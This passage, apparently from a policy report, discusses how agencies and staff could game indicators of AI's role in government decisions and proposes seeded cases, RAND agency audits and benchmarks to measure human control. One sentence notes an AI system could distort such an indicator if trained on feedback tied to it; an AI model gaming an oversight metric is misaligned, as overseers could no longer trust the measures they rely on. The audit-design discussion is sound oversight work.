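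Other indicators have similar weak points. An agency can lower AI's recorded share of decisions by having someone click "approve" on each one. It can reduce the measured concentration of its suppliers by signing contracts with companies that all use the same model. Staff who know when the day without AI is coming can save the easy files for it. An AI system could also distort an indicator without anyone planning it if its developers train it on feedback that depends on the indicator.

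Tests are harder to game when passing them requires the ability they are meant to measure. The main way staff can prepare for a surprise change of policy is to keep their system easy to redirect, which is what the ministry wants. The same is true of seeded cases, as long as the planted mistakes vary and nobody outside the testing team knows them in advance. Keeping rewards and punishments separate from the results also helps, because a manager who will lose a bonus over a low catch rate has a reason to find out which cases are fake.

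### Agency audits

RAND is developing agency audits that would combine some of these tests. According to RAND, developers and others already assess whether each new model could help with cyberattacks or increase biological risks, but nobody has had a way to assess how it affects human agency. Governments, companies and researchers could use the audits to make that assessment.

Moon and Boudreaux want benchmarks that detect when an AI system reduces the number of people in the groups that settle a decision, influences the outcome, or shapes which options people see. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of these groups as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

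Some of these indicators are worth testing in each new model. A laboratory could check whether a model leaves out options that experts would have included, whether its drafts change when the policy does, and whether it points out that a question involves a choice of values. It could run these tests before any agency buys the model and compare the results across models.

The same model can be a tool in one office and the effective ruler of another. The difference depends on the office, not the model: how many files each official gets, who can change the instructions, and whether anyone remembers how to do the work. Authority can also shift over years while the model stays the same, as staff leave and habits change. Testing models on release would miss that shift, so an agency would need regular audits of its own.

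At the licensing agency, an audit could start with the aims. The auditor would ask the director for a policy change that nobody had prepared for, and test whether a copy of the system followed it on old files. If it didn't, the auditor would find out whether the supplier could make it comply. The auditor would then use seeded cases and a rival list of options to see how many of the decisions AI appears to make are really reviewed by people. The days without AI could come last, because they cost the most and concern how easily the agency could reverse course. The auditor would publish each result with its uncertainty, the previous years' figures and the name of whoever supplied the data.
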